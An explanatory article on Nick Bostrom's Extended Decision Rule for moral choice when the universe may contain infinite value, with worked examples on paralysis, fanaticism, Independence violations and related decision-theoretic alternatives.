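# Bostrom's Extended Decision Rule for choices involving infinite value

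## Why infinite value defeats the ordinary expected-value rule

The Extended Decision Rule (EDR) is a procedure for choosing between acts when the world may contain an infinite amount of good or bad. Roughly, an agent who follows EDR first compares the chances of infinite outcomes, then uses ordinary finite calculation if those chances tie. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the rule in *Infinite Ethics*, which circulated in preprint from 2003 and was published in *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2011. He examined it as one of several possible repairs to a family of moral theories, without endorsing it. EDR is meant to address a breakdown in the usual method of choosing under uncertainty when infinite value is possible.

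### Expected value and the summing of goods

The ordinary rule is to maximize expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes how to calculate it: multiply the value an act would produce in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then add the results. Suppose a relief agency has one truck. It can send the truck to a near village, where it will certainly save 10 people, or to a far village, where it will save 20 if the road is open, which has a probability of 60 per cent. The near village has an expected value of 10 lives, and the far one has an expected value of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12. The agency should therefore try the far village, despite a 40 per cent risk of saving nobody. The encyclopedia's rule is to perform the act of maximum expected utility "if there is one", and when infinite value is involved, there may not be one.

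To use the method in ethics, an agent needs a number for the value of each possible world. Aggregative consequentialist theories supply one. They hold that the rightness of an act depends on whether its consequences raise or lower the value in the world, and that a world's value is the sum, or something like the sum, of the values of its parts. The parts that bear value, which philosophers call locations, might be people, experiences, or regions of space and time. Classical utilitarians, who add up pleasure and subtract pain, are the best-known aggregative consequentialists.

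Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that most such theorists also take the sum to be impartial, giving every location the same weight wherever and whenever it lies. A headache in a distant galaxy then counts as much as one next door, so the size of the whole universe affects the sum.

### How an infinite total stops the calculation

Bostrom defines a canonically infinite world as one in which, for some fixed positive amount ε, infinitely many locations have a value of at least ε and infinitely many have a value of −ε or lower. A world with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many wretched ones would qualify if the value of each life differed from zero by at least ε. Requiring a fixed ε rules out worlds in which the values shrink so fast from one location to the next that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.

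If infinitely many lives are worth 1 each, their total positive value is infinite, and saving one more life adds 1 to it. In cardinal arithmetic, which measures the sizes of infinite collections, infinity plus one is the same infinity. If the lives are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a new life can take number 1 while every other life moves up one place. The enlarged collection then uses exactly the same numbers as before. Subtracting a finite amount also leaves the total unchanged. Since a human being can do only a finite amount of good or harm, no human act changes the total positive value.

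Even an infinitely large change in value can leave the total unchanged. Tarsney and Wilkinson compare two worlds that contain the same infinite set of locations, each worth 1 in the first world and 2 in the second. Nearly everyone would call the second world better, but both totals are infinite, so comparing totals ranks the worlds as equal. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, traces this to the number system behind the standard theory of sums, which has only one positive infinity, so all infinitely valuable things count as equal.

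A canonically infinite world is in a worse state still, because it has a bad side too, and then there is no total at all. Bostrom shows this with infinitely many locations worth +k and infinitely many worth −k. Group them in one way and the sum runs

(k + k − k) + (k + k − k) + …

Each bracket is worth k, so the sum grows to positive infinity. Group them in another way,

(k − k − k) + (k − k − k) + …

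and each bracket is worth −k, so the sum falls to negative infinity. Both procedures use up an infinite supply of each kind of term. Other groupings give any finite multiple of k one likes. To reach 3k, for instance, put three good locations at the front and pair off all the rest, one good with one bad, so that every later bracket is zero. An impartial theorist has no ground for preferring one grouping to another, since nothing about the happy people entitles them to go first.

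Some infinite sums give the same result in any order. For example, the series 1 − 1 + ½ − ½ + ¼ − ¼ + … always sums to zero because its terms shrink quickly enough. In a canonically infinite world the terms do not shrink, so the world's net value is undefined.

If the value of the world is the same infinity, or is undefined, whatever one does, then no act is better than any other. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis. It implies that ending world hunger is morally no better than causing a famine. Bostrom thinks this refutes any theory that implies it, and he expects even hardened utilitarians, who already accept many uncomfortable implications, to agree.

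Changing what goes into the sum does not help much. Average utilitarians care about well-being per person, but a finite gain divided among infinitely many people does not change the average. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, face the same problem. So do people who accept duties not to kill or lie but also give some weight to total well-being. Their concern for total well-being no longer guides their choices, and whether the rest of their theory still gives sensible guidance depends on how it is constructed.

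### Why a small probability is enough

A natural reply is that the world may well be finite, in which case all the sums come out as usual. But an agent who is unsure has to put both possibilities into the expected-value formula. Suppose that feeding the starving would be worth +1,000 in a finite world and causing a famine −1,000, and that the agent gives a probability of one in a million to the world holding infinite good and only finite bad. The expected value of feeding the starving is then

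0.999999 × 1,000 + 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞

and the expected value of causing the famine is

0.999999 × (−1,000) + 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞

The finite terms, which contain everything the agent cares about here, have no effect on the answer. Lowering the probability of the infinite possibility to one in a trillion changes nothing, since any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. If that possibility is a canonically infinite world, the second term in each line is undefined, so the sum is too. Tarsney and Wilkinson write that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined. An agent can keep using the ordinary rule only by giving infinite worlds a probability of exactly zero.

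Cosmology makes that hard to justify. Bostrom judged in 2011 that the world is probably infinite, based on the curvature of space. In the standard Big Bang model, space may be flat, open or closed. Flat space follows ordinary school geometry at the largest scales, open space is negatively curved, and closed space is like a three-dimensional version of the surface of a ball. Assuming space has the simplest overall shape, it is infinite if flat or open and finite if closed.

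Newer measurements have changed the evidence only slightly. Cosmologists express curvature as a number that is zero for flat space and positive for open space. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) puts it at 0.0019, with an uncertainty of 0.0015, which is consistent with flatness. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which analyses a large survey of galaxies and quasars, mildly favours an open universe, by about two standard deviations, but is also consistent with a flat one.

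The assumption about overall shape is weaker. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a long-standing misconception that measuring curvature settles whether space is infinite. A flat space can close up on itself, like the screen of an old video game where a ship that leaves on the right comes back on the left, and there are 18 possible topologies, or overall forms, for flat space. Three decades of searches have found no definitive evidence that our space does this, but they have ruled out only some of the possibilities. Cortês, Lahav and Liddle (2026), in *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)*, describe an infinite flat universe as the usual hypothesis but say that observations cannot establish whether it is true. Bostrom's "probably" therefore depends on simplicity as well as data. However, the argument for paralysis requires a much weaker claim than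 "probably", and nothing in these findings comes close to ruling out an infinite universe.

An infinite space would also contain infinitely many people, with both good and bad lives. Bostrom reasons that each planet has some chance of giving rise to intelligent life, so infinitely many planets will, with probability one, produce infinitely many people. (This assumes that the chance does not shrink toward zero from one planet to the next.) Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, reach a stronger conclusion from inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. In nearly all models of inflation, the process never stops everywhere at once, and each region where it has stopped is infinite as seen from inside. Quantum mechanics allows only finitely many distinct histories in a finite region over a finite time. With infinitely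 many such finite regions, every physically possible history, good or bad, occurs infinitely often.

Tarsney and Wilkinson note that inflation is influential but still in dispute. They add that the universe could also be infinite in time, since on some versions of the leading cosmological model it lasts forever in a state where random fluctuations can occasionally produce life. Bostrom thinks it is reasonable to consider a canonically infinite world more likely than a core melt at any particular nuclear reactor, a risk nobody thinks it sensible to ignore.

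### Why the ethical case is harder than Pascal's wager

Infinite stakes have troubled decision theorists since the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to wager on God. As in the famine example, a positive probability multiplied by an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Bostrom points out that a person offered Pascal's wager has a way out that the moral theorist lacks.

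A person can escape the wager by denying that the reward is infinitely valuable to them. On a common view of rationality, a person's reasons for acting depend on their preferences, and choices are evidence of preferences. Someone who turns down the wager after careful thought has shown only that they do not want Heaven infinitely more than they want ordinary pleasures, which is not irrational.

An aggregationist cannot reply in the same way, because in aggregationism the value of a world is a sum and does not depend on how strongly anybody wants it. If infinitely many locations are each worth more than some fixed positive amount v, then the first thousand are worth more than 1,000v, the first million are worth more than 1,000,000v, and the sum eventually exceeds any finite limit. An aggregationist who denies that such a world has infinite value must stop adding values, and so abandon the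 theory. Bostrom also thinks that aggregationists cannot leave the problem to decision theorists. Decision theory works well when values have finite upper and lower limits, but aggregationists insist on values without limits. If no workable method of choice can accommodate those values, that counts against aggregationism.

Bostrom concedes in a footnote that some theories of prudence also face the problem of infinite value. If a person's good is the sum of the good in each day of their life, for instance, an endless happy life is infinitely good for them whatever they prefer.

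### Where the Extended Decision Rule makes its change

To see what a repair could alter, Bostrom divides an aggregative consequentialist theory into four rules.

| Rule | What it settles | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Value rule | Which things have value, and how much | Differs between theories: pleasure, satisfied preferences, virtue and so on |
| Domain rule | Which part of reality to count | The entire cosmos |
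| Aggregation rule | How to combine the local values | Ordinary cardinal addition |
| Selection rule | How to get from the totals to right and wrong acts | Maximize expected value |

Altering the value rule is not promising, because a canonically infinite world contains infinitely many instances of whatever one takes to be valuable, whether pleasure or democracy. That leaves the other three rules. Changes to the aggregation rule include comparing infinite worlds location by location, comparing the density of value in them, and replacing ordinary totals with hyperreal numbers, which come in many different infinite sizes. A changed domain rule can discount distant value or count only what an act causes. For the selection rule, alternatives to EDR include "infinity shades", which ignores every possible world that contains infinite value, and "class action", which judges a whole class of similar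 acts together.

EDR changes only the last of the four rules in the table. Someone who adopts it still counts the entire cosmos and adds values in the ordinary way, so they still have no total for a canonically infinite world. They give up the claim that a right act is one that maximizes the expected value of the world.

Bostrom judges each repair by four tests. It has to end the paralysis in which every act comes out equal. It should avoid fanaticism, the tendency of a tiny chance of infinite value to override any finite consideration. It should keep to the spirit of aggregative consequentialism, since a theorist who throws out too many of the intuitions behind the view has in effect abandoned it. And it should not introduce distortions, which are subtler errors in everyday moral reasoning. Only the first test allows no compromise, because a repair that leaves the paralysis in place is useless.

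Bostrom leaves open how wide a range of cases a theory must get right. On the strictest standard, one sufficiently implausible verdict in any conceivable case, even a physically impossible one, is enough to reject a theory. A more lenient critic asks for sensible advice in cases that are at least somewhat realistic, including any that we have a non-trivial chance of meeting, and may forgive a few odd verdicts in return for simplicity or completeness. The laxest standard requires only that the theory normally avoid perverse advice in the situations we are most likely to face. Unrepaired aggregative consequentialism fails even this standard, because every decision anyone actually makes involves some probability that the world is canonically infinite. A repair that works only if the universe has certain features cannot meet the strictest standard, but it may meet one of the others.

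## Applying the Extended Decision Rule in two steps

Even someone with good reason to think the world is infinite should give some probability to its being finite. EDR uses that probability. If nothing we do can matter in the infinite case, perhaps we should base our choice on the finite case.

### From dominance to a general rule

Bostrom first compares two acts, feeding the starving and committing genocide, in a world that may be finite or canonically infinite. If the world is canonically infinite, neither act is better, because neither changes the world's total value. If it is finite, feeding the starving is better. Feeding the starving therefore dominates genocide, in the decision-theoretic sense that it is never worse and sometimes better. Bostrom suggests that this gives an agent a moral reason to choose it.

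The argument requires no infinite sums, and it works as long as the probability that the world is finite is above zero. An agent who is 99.9999 per cent sure that the world is canonically infinite gets the same advice as one who is almost certain that it is finite.

But dominance alone settles few real choices. The relief agency's far village is the better destination if the road is open and the worse one if it is closed, so neither destination dominates. Some acts might also change the chance of an infinite outcome. Bostrom therefore generalizes dominance into a rule that covers both cases.

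For each available act A, let P(∞+ | A) be the agent's probability, given that they do A, that the world contains infinite good and at most a finite amount of bad. Let P(∞− | A) be their probability, given that they do A, that the world contains infinite bad and at most a finite amount of good. EDR has two steps.

The first step is to find the acts for which P(∞+ | A) − P(∞− | A) is greatest. If there is only one, it is the right act and all the others are wrong.

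If several acts tie in step one, step two is to calculate, for each of them, the expected value of the world given that act and given that the world is finite, meaning it contains only finite amounts of good and bad. The acts with the highest expected value are right and the others are wrong.

A world can affect the calculation in four ways, depending on how much good and bad it contains.

| | Finite bad | Infinite bad |
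|---|---|---|
| **Finite good** | Supplies the values in step two | Counts against the act in step one |
| **Infinite good** | Counts in the act's favour in step one | Counts for neither side in step one, and is left out of step two |

Canonically infinite worlds belong in the bottom right. On Bostrom's reading of cosmology, the actual world probably does too, so an agent may base their decision on possibilities they consider unlikely.

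Suppose an agent has three acts to choose from:

| Act | Chance of infinite good | Chance of infinite bad | Difference | Expected value if finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 100 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 | −1,000 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 5,000 |

Step one removes C because 0.009 is less than 0.010, so C's large finite advantage is never considered. Step two compares A with B, and A wins by 100 to −1,000. If C's chance of infinite bad had been 0.011 instead of 0.012, all three acts would have tied at step one and C would have won easily at step two. Step one has lexical priority over step two, so no finite gain can make up for even the smallest shortfall at step one.

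### Schlesinger's principle and the chance of infinite bad

Step one adapts a principle that George Schlesinger proposed for Pascal's wager. Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) explains why the wager needs such a principle. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does wagering only if your lottery ticket wins. Even going for a beer has infinite expected value if there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God anyway, so Pascal's reasoning supports every act equally.

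Schlesinger answers that when every option has infinite expected value, one should choose the one most likely to secure the reward. That rules out the coin and the lottery ticket. Hájek finds the principle plausible on its face but points out that Pascal never appeals to it, so it cannot rescue the original argument. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, support the intuition with a choice between two heavens that offer equal happiness at every moment. The chance of getting in is 0.000001 for the first and 0.999999 for the second, and anyone who doesn't get in is annihilated. Obviously one should prefer the second, although a naive calculation gives both an infinite expected value.

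But Schlesinger's principle depends only on the chance of infinite good. In the three-act case it would select C, which has the highest chance of infinite good, even though C also has the highest chance of infinite bad. Bostrom describes step one as a generalization or correction of the principle, since it subtracts the chance of infinite bad. Step two uses finite values to break ties when the infinite considerations balance. Jackson and Rogers likewise hold that finite consequences matter only when the infinite ones are balanced.

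### Gambles that plain expected value cannot rank

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) describe six gambles that show what the two steps add. The first three have a 50 per cent chance of infinite value and differ only in the consolation prize. The other three have no finite outcome.

| Gamble | Outcomes | Plain expected value | Step one | Step two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity or Something | 0.5 of +∞, 0.5 of 10,000 | ∞ | 0.5 | 10,000 |
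| Infinity or Nothing | 0.5 of +∞, 0.5 of 0 | ∞ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Infinity or Bust | 0.5 of +∞, 0.5 of −10,000 | ∞ | 0.5 | −10,000 |
| Biased Positive Infinity | 0.9 of +∞, 0.1 of −∞ | Undefined | 0.8 | Not needed |
| Fair Infinity | 0.5 of +∞, 0.5 of −∞ | Undefined | 0 | Not needed |
| Biased Negative Infinity | 0.1 of +∞, 0.9 of −∞ | Undefined | −0.8 | Not needed |

Plain expected value ties the first three and gives no answer for the rest. Chen and Rubio argue that a rational agent would rank each trio in the order shown, and EDR produces that order in both cases. Chen and Rubio get the order by replacing ∞ with surreal numbers, a system the mathematician John Conway invented, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. EDR compares probabilities first and finite values afterwards, so it never multiplies anything by infinity and needs no new numbers.

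When step one ends in a tie, the Extended Decision Rule (EDR) needs some chance of a finite world to break it. Suppose the choice is between Fair Infinity and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of infinite good, a 0.4 chance of infinite bad and a 0.2 chance of a canonically infinite world. Both score zero at step one. Neither can lead to a finite world, so step two has nothing to average. Bostrom therefore makes EDR's ability to avoid paralysis depend on a non-zero probability that the world is finite.

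### Choices the user still has to make

Bostrom states EDR in terms of the agent's own probabilities, so under the rule, someone with a groundless conviction that genocide will bring about infinite good would act rightly by committing it. In a note, Bostrom allows a stricter version that uses "reasonable" or "rational" credences instead, so that a well-meaning person who reasons badly can still do wrong.

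Bostrom also assumes that the agent has finitely many acts available, because with infinitely many there might be no best one. For example, a god who could always create a slightly better world would have no right act, since under step two an act is wrong if a better one is available. Even with finitely many acts, the rule is demanding because it classes the second-best act as wrong. Defenders could add that an act close enough to the best counts as right for practical purposes, and ordinary consequentialists face the same issue in a finite world.

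A less obvious choice is how to interpret "given A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two main accounts of probability on the supposition that an agent does something, one from evidential decision theory and one from causal decision theory. Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that ordinary conditional probabilities belong to the evidential account. They reflect both what an act indicates about the world and what it causes, whereas causal theorists try to count only what it causes.

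EDR as written uses conditional probabilities, which can matter a great deal at step one. Suppose someone thinks that generous people are slightly more common in universes whose creator gives everyone eternal bliss. Their generosity is evidence about which universe they live in, though it cannot affect which one it is. Their probability of infinite good might be 0.0201 if they donate and 0.0200 if they do not. If the probability of infinite bad is the same either way, they should donate under EDR, however much finite value is lost. With causal probabilities, the two acts would tie at step one, and the choice would depend on their finite value. Bostrom notes that evidential and causal decision theory can disagree about infinite cases even without the special set-ups, such as Newcomb's problem, that philosophers use to separate them. He later considers restricting moral concern to what an act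 causes.

The user must also decide whether to distinguish sizes of infinity, which mathematicians call cardinalities. For instance, a line has more points than there are counting numbers, because no way of pairing them gives every point its own number. Bostrom suggests adding a stage to EDR for each size, starting with the largest, so that smaller infinities break ties between options that are equal on the larger ones, and finite values come last.

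Extra stages can reverse a decision. One of Chen and Rubio's examples, treated as a choice between whole worlds, has three possible gods. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena saves everybody, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns the rest. The agent gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with 0.1 left for no god. If all the infinities are the same size, following Zeus scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 at step one and atheism scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. If Apollo's reward for atheists is instead a larger infinity than any other at stake, only that reward counts at the first stage. Atheism has a 0.1 chance of it and following Zeus has none, so atheism wins even though the agent's probabilities have not changed.

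This extension covers only infinities that differ in cardinality. Bostrom is less sure how EDR should distinguish between infinities of the same cardinality, such as those in Tarsney and Wilkinson's pair of worlds, because strict priority may not be plausible there.

### Why step two can violate Independence

Step two ranks acts by how good the world would be if it were finite, regardless of how likely each act is to leave it finite. Ignoring this likelihood makes no difference to the choice between famine relief and genocide, because Bostrom assumes that neither act affects whether the world is infinite. When acts do affect this, EDR can conflict with a standard axiom of rational choice.

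The axiom is Independence. For any lotteries X, Y and Z, and any probability p above zero, it requires that X is at least as good as Y exactly when a p chance of X, with Z otherwise, is at least as good as a p chance of Y, with Z otherwise. The idea is that Z is common to both sides, so it should not affect how they compare.

Chen and Rubio note that plain expected value breaks this axiom once infinities are allowed. A sure 10 is better than a sure 0, but if each is mixed half-and-half with an infinite good, both mixtures are worth ∞. EDR handles this case correctly, since the mixtures tie at step one and step two favours the one containing 10. EDR has trouble with other cases, but the argument below is deduced from the wording of the rule and is not a published objection.

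Let L1 be a sure finite world worth 10. Let L2 be a 50% chance of a finite world worth 11 and a 50% chance of a canonically infinite world. Neither has any chance of purely infinite good or bad, so they tie at step one. At step two, an agent who follows EDR compares their values given that the world is finite, which are 10 for L1 and 11 for L2. The agent therefore chooses L2, and would do so even if L2 had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing the finite world.

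Now mix each lottery half-and-half with a sure finite world worth 0. The first mixture is always finite, and its expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The second has a 0.25 chance of 11, a 0.25 chance of the canonically infinite world and a 0.5 chance of 0. It is finite with probability 0.75, so its expected value given finitude is

(0.25 × 11 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 3.67

The agent now prefers the mixture containing L1. The added zero makes up half of the finite possibilities in the first mixture but two-thirds in the second, because the second's canonically infinite branch is excluded from the average.

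The reversal would affect planning. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets to choose between L1 and L2 (heads) or receives the world worth 0 (tails). Before the toss, the best plan under EDR is to take L1 on heads, but once the coin has landed heads, the best choice under EDR is L2. Before the toss, the agent would give up one unit of value in every finite outcome to bind themselves to L1, since 4 is more than 3.67.

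A defender of EDR could reply that such cases are unusual. If all the acts that survive step one leave the world equally likely to be finite, no reversal of this kind can occur. This reply may satisfy someone who wants only sensible advice in ordinary situations, but it does not meet the strictest of Bostrom's standards.

### A lexicographic alternative

Lexicographic expected value preserves the priority of infinite value without violating Independence. As Smith explains, this method gives each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single one. To compare two acts, an agent takes the probability-weighted average of each position in the list, then compares the averages in the first position, moving to the second only if the first is tied. Smith's example is a doctor with three drugs that would cure a patient but carry a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 risk of killing them. If death has infinite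 disvalue, all three drugs are equally bad. If death is worth (−1, 0), the drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor should use the third.

We can imitate EDR by giving an infinitely good world the value (1, 0), an infinitely bad one (−1, 0) and a finite world of value v the pair (0, v). The probability-weighted average of the first numbers is then the difference that EDR uses in step one. The same average of the second numbers is EDR's step-two figure multiplied by the probability that the world is finite.

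This multiplication can change the verdict even without a canonically infinite world. Suppose one gamble has a 0.5 chance of infinite good and a 0.5 chance of a finite 10, while a second has a 0.6 chance of infinite good, a 0.1 chance of infinite bad and a 0.3 chance of a finite 12. Both score 0.5 at step one. EDR then ranks the second gamble higher, by 12 to 10, while the lexicographic method ranks the first higher, by 5 to 3.6. The first also ranks higher under Chen and Rubio's surreal numbers.

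Comparing L1 and L2 also requires assigning a pair to the canonically infinite world, and the simplest choice is (0, 0). L1 then scores (0, 10) and L2 scores (0, 5.5), while their mixtures with the zero world score (0, 5) and (0, 2.75). L1 ranks above L2, and L1's mixture ranks above L2's, as Independence requires.

The drawback is that a canonically infinite world now has the same value as a finite world worth zero. It is better than a finite world worth −1 and worse than one worth 1, although ordinary addition gives it no total. The choice of zero also affects the ranking. With (0, 50) instead, L2 would score (0, 30.5) and beat L1. EDR avoids choosing a number by leaving canonically infinite worlds out of the average.

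A better set of lists would not remove the need to choose. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets out Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that a ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive and satisfies Independence if and only if some lexicographic expected utility represents it. A ranking is complete if any two lotteries are comparable, and transitive if X is at least as good as Z whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z. Anyone who wants all three properties must therefore give canonically infinite worlds a definite place in the same ranking as finite ones, and the ordinary sum of an infinite world's values cannot determine that place.

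## When small chances of infinite value decide everything

At step one, even the smallest difference in the chances of infinite value decides the choice. Bostrom gives the example of an act that raises the chance of infinite good by 0.00000000000001 per cent, or one in ten quadrillion, and leaves the chance of infinite bad unchanged. The act is also certain to destroy a million human species in a galactic-scale calamity. Under EDR, an agent ought to do it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

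Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem and has two worries about it. The first is that EDR's verdict is dreadful. A critic who holds theories to the strictest standard will reject EDR for that reason alone, but a more lenient critic may excuse a bad verdict in a case nobody will ever face.

The other worry is about the choices people face now. Any coherent story about infinite value, however bizarre, presumably deserves some positive probability. One such story is that a deity will use its infinite powers for good or ill depending on what we do. An agent who follows EDR would have to attend to such stories before famine or war, because even a tiny difference in the probability of infinite value outranks both.

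Consequentialists who consider only finite values already face a milder form of this problem, because a one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster can outweigh anything else if the disaster is big enough. In practice, they can often reply that the chance is too small for the value at stake, as a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion people is worth only a thousandth of a life. When the value is infinite, they would have to show that the chance is zero or infinitesimal, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could justify such confidence. He also distinguishes fanaticism from the complaint that utilitarianism is too demanding. The problem with fanaticism is where it directs people's effort, so requiring less effort would not solve it.

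### Whether remote possibilities cancel out

A defender of EDR might say that the strange stories balance each other. For every story in which genocide brings about infinite good, we can imagine an equally probable one in which it brings about infinite bad. If we know nothing that favours either, step one ends in a tie and we decide by ordinary finite considerations.

Bostrom replies that the balance would have to be perfect, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". Our probabilities for such stories depend on how simple they seem, loose analogies, what authorities have said, and hunches. It would be almost miraculous if these influences cancelled exactly, and even a remainder of 10⁻¹⁹ would decide the matter. The defence then makes things worse, because the agent must accept any finite sacrifice for the sake of a hunch.

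We have a little evidence, so the defender can't rely on the claim that a rational agent with no evidence gives opposite stories exactly equal probabilities. For instance, far more religious traditions have promised eternal rewards for charity than for genocide, and someone who gives those traditions any weight won't consider the two equally likely to be rewarded.

### Facts that would make the rule's advice acceptable

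Bostrom therefore considers the opposite defence, that infinite considerations do favour some acts, roughly the ones common morality already favours. He calls this kind of factual premise an empirical stabilizing assumption.

In Bostrom's theological example, God holds humanity collectively responsible, and humans are the only intelligent species in a finite universe. If their combined moral merit passes a certain threshold, everyone receives an infinitely long life in Heaven; otherwise, God ends the world. Someone who thought this was by far the most likely way for infinite value to arise would have reason under EDR to behave well and encourage others to do the same.

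In the naturalistic example, our descendants discover new physics that lets them create infinitely many people in an otherwise finite cosmos. An agent who follows EDR should try to raise the chance that humanity survives, gains this power and uses it well. Ending world hunger seems more likely to help than to hurt that chance, while genocide seems more likely to hurt it. The agent doesn't have to think success is likely, because EDR requires only that the agent compare the available acts.

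At step one, a world counts in an act's favour only if it contains a finite amount of bad. The naturalistic example may not meet this condition, depending on what the locations of value are. If they are whole lives, a world with infinitely many happy lives could qualify. If they are experiences, and infinitely many of the new people have a toothache at some point, their world contains infinite bad as well as infinite good. That makes it canonically infinite, so it counts neither for nor against the act.

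Bostrom adds that, while we know so little about infinite possibilities, EDR might make studying them a top priority. Building a fairer, richer and better-educated society may be an efficient way to ensure that people eventually understand these questions and act on the answers, so EDR need not mean diverting everyone into cosmology and theology. He concludes that its practical consequences "may not be all that radical".

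This does reduce the problem, but only if a stabilizing assumption is true. Such an assumption is false in some possible worlds, so EDR still fails the strictest standard, and Bostrom is not sure that a strong enough one is true even in ours. Identifying the most likely infinite scenario is also not enough, because step one depends on how much an act changes the chance of an infinite outcome. A less likely scenario could be decisive if our acts changed its probability more.

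Counting only what an act causes would exclude the donor in the earlier example, whose generosity is merely evidence of living in a blissful universe, but not a deity who responds to our acts or descendants whose existence depends on them. Relativity and cosmology together suggest that we can affect only finitely many locations of value, because our acts can't affect anything that light from here could not reach. But an agent should give some probability to current physics being wrong, and under EDR any probability of affecting infinite value is enough to decide the choice. Bostrom sees no reason to think that dangerous causal links to infinite value are much less likely than dangerous correlations, so he finds no significant benefit in adding the restriction to EDR. The restriction also has the drawback that an act could be right or wrong even though it was known to make no difference to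 the value of the world.

Even if EDR gave acceptable advice, its reasons for that advice might be unacceptable. On the naturalistic assumption, EDR implies that genocide is ultimately wrong because it worsens the balance between the chances of infinite good and infinite bad. A defender can answer that the immediate reasons are still the usual ones: genocide harms huge numbers of people, leads to war and destroys opportunities for cooperation. The defender can add that only the ultimate reason is obscure, and that most people have never heard of the ultimate reasons in Kant's ethics either.

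That answer still leaves EDR dependent on remote possibilities. Suppose the evidence that the world is canonically infinite grew ever stronger, while the links between our acts and infinite outcomes grew ever weaker. Under EDR, genocide would be wrong only as long as some link, or some slight chance of a finite world, remained. Bostrom asks whether the wrongness of genocide could "dangle on such a dainty thread". The victims would suffer just as much in an infinite world, and it is hard to believe that the case against killing them depends on the chance that the world is finite.

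### Ignoring infinite worlds instead

If step one causes the fanaticism, one might drop that step. A familiar way to keep very unlikely outcomes from deciding a choice is to ignore every possibility below some threshold of probability. Bostrom objects that a threshold low enough to include nuclear accidents would also include infinite worlds, which he thinks are more likely than such accidents.

The infinity shades rule ignores infinite worlds, however probable they are, and applies ordinary expected value to the rest, so it needs no threshold. Our moral intuitions developed without any thought of infinite value, so a rule that leaves it out may match them fairly well. The rule would fail badly if someone could knowingly bring about an infinite good, but we may never be in that position.

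Bostrom's *Research Council* case shows a problem in a more familiar setting. A funder must choose between two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to explore a theory on which the world is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge group a theory on which it is finite. Funding a true theory does more good than funding a false one. On all ordinary considerations, the Oxford application is slightly better. The following illustrative numbers give the local benefit of each grant if the two theories are equally probable.

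| Grant | Benefit if the world is infinite | Benefit if the world is finite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 105 | 15 | 60 |
| Cambridge | 10 | 100 | 55 |

A funder wearing infinity shades considers only the finite column and so chooses Cambridge, by 100 to 15. They would choose it even if the evidence for an infinite world were 99 per cent conclusive. Bostrom thinks this distortion could easily arise in practice, unlike the destruction of a million species.

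He raises the case only against infinity shades, but the wording of EDR implies the same verdict. Neither grant changes what the universe is like, so if nothing else separates them, they tie at step one. Step two compares their value assuming the world is finite, and Cambridge again wins by 100 to 15. The same distortion can occur whenever step one ties and an act's benefits depend on whether the world is infinite. The funder could avoid it by finding a slight reason to think one grant makes infinite good more likely, but that reason would decide the choice regardless of the applications' merits, which is the fanaticism problem again.

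### When finite worlds have no average

Infinity shades and step two both require an average over finite worlds. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that this average may not exist, even if every possible world has a finite value.

The standard example is the Pasadena game. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with the payoffs alternating between gains and losses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

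1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The total depends on the order of addition, as it does for the values in a canonically infinite world, and no order is more correct than another. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any gamble that offers a chance to play it.

Wilkinson thinks that the future of civilization may resemble such a game. In the model, life spreads into clusters so far apart that a catastrophe in one cannot reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and the total value of the future is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last. That value may be positive or negative, since the future could be one of immense misery. Take the case in which a cluster is as likely to found another as to die out. Wilkinson approximates the resulting probabilities with what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value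 v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

where a and b are positive constants. To find the expected value, one multiplies v by p(v) and adds up the results over every v. For large v the product shrinks only as fast as 1/√v, so the positive side adds up to infinity and the negative side to minus infinity. Making good futures more likely than bad ones changes the constants on each side but leaves both sides infinite.

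The model is speculative, but an agent need not believe it to face the problem. As with the Pasadena game, any positive probability of the Aquila game makes the whole calculation undefined. Wilkinson points out that the problem also affects a decision rule that sets infinite outcomes aside. Step two of EDR could therefore fail to give a verdict, even after step one has ended in a tie and the agent has supposed that the world is finite.

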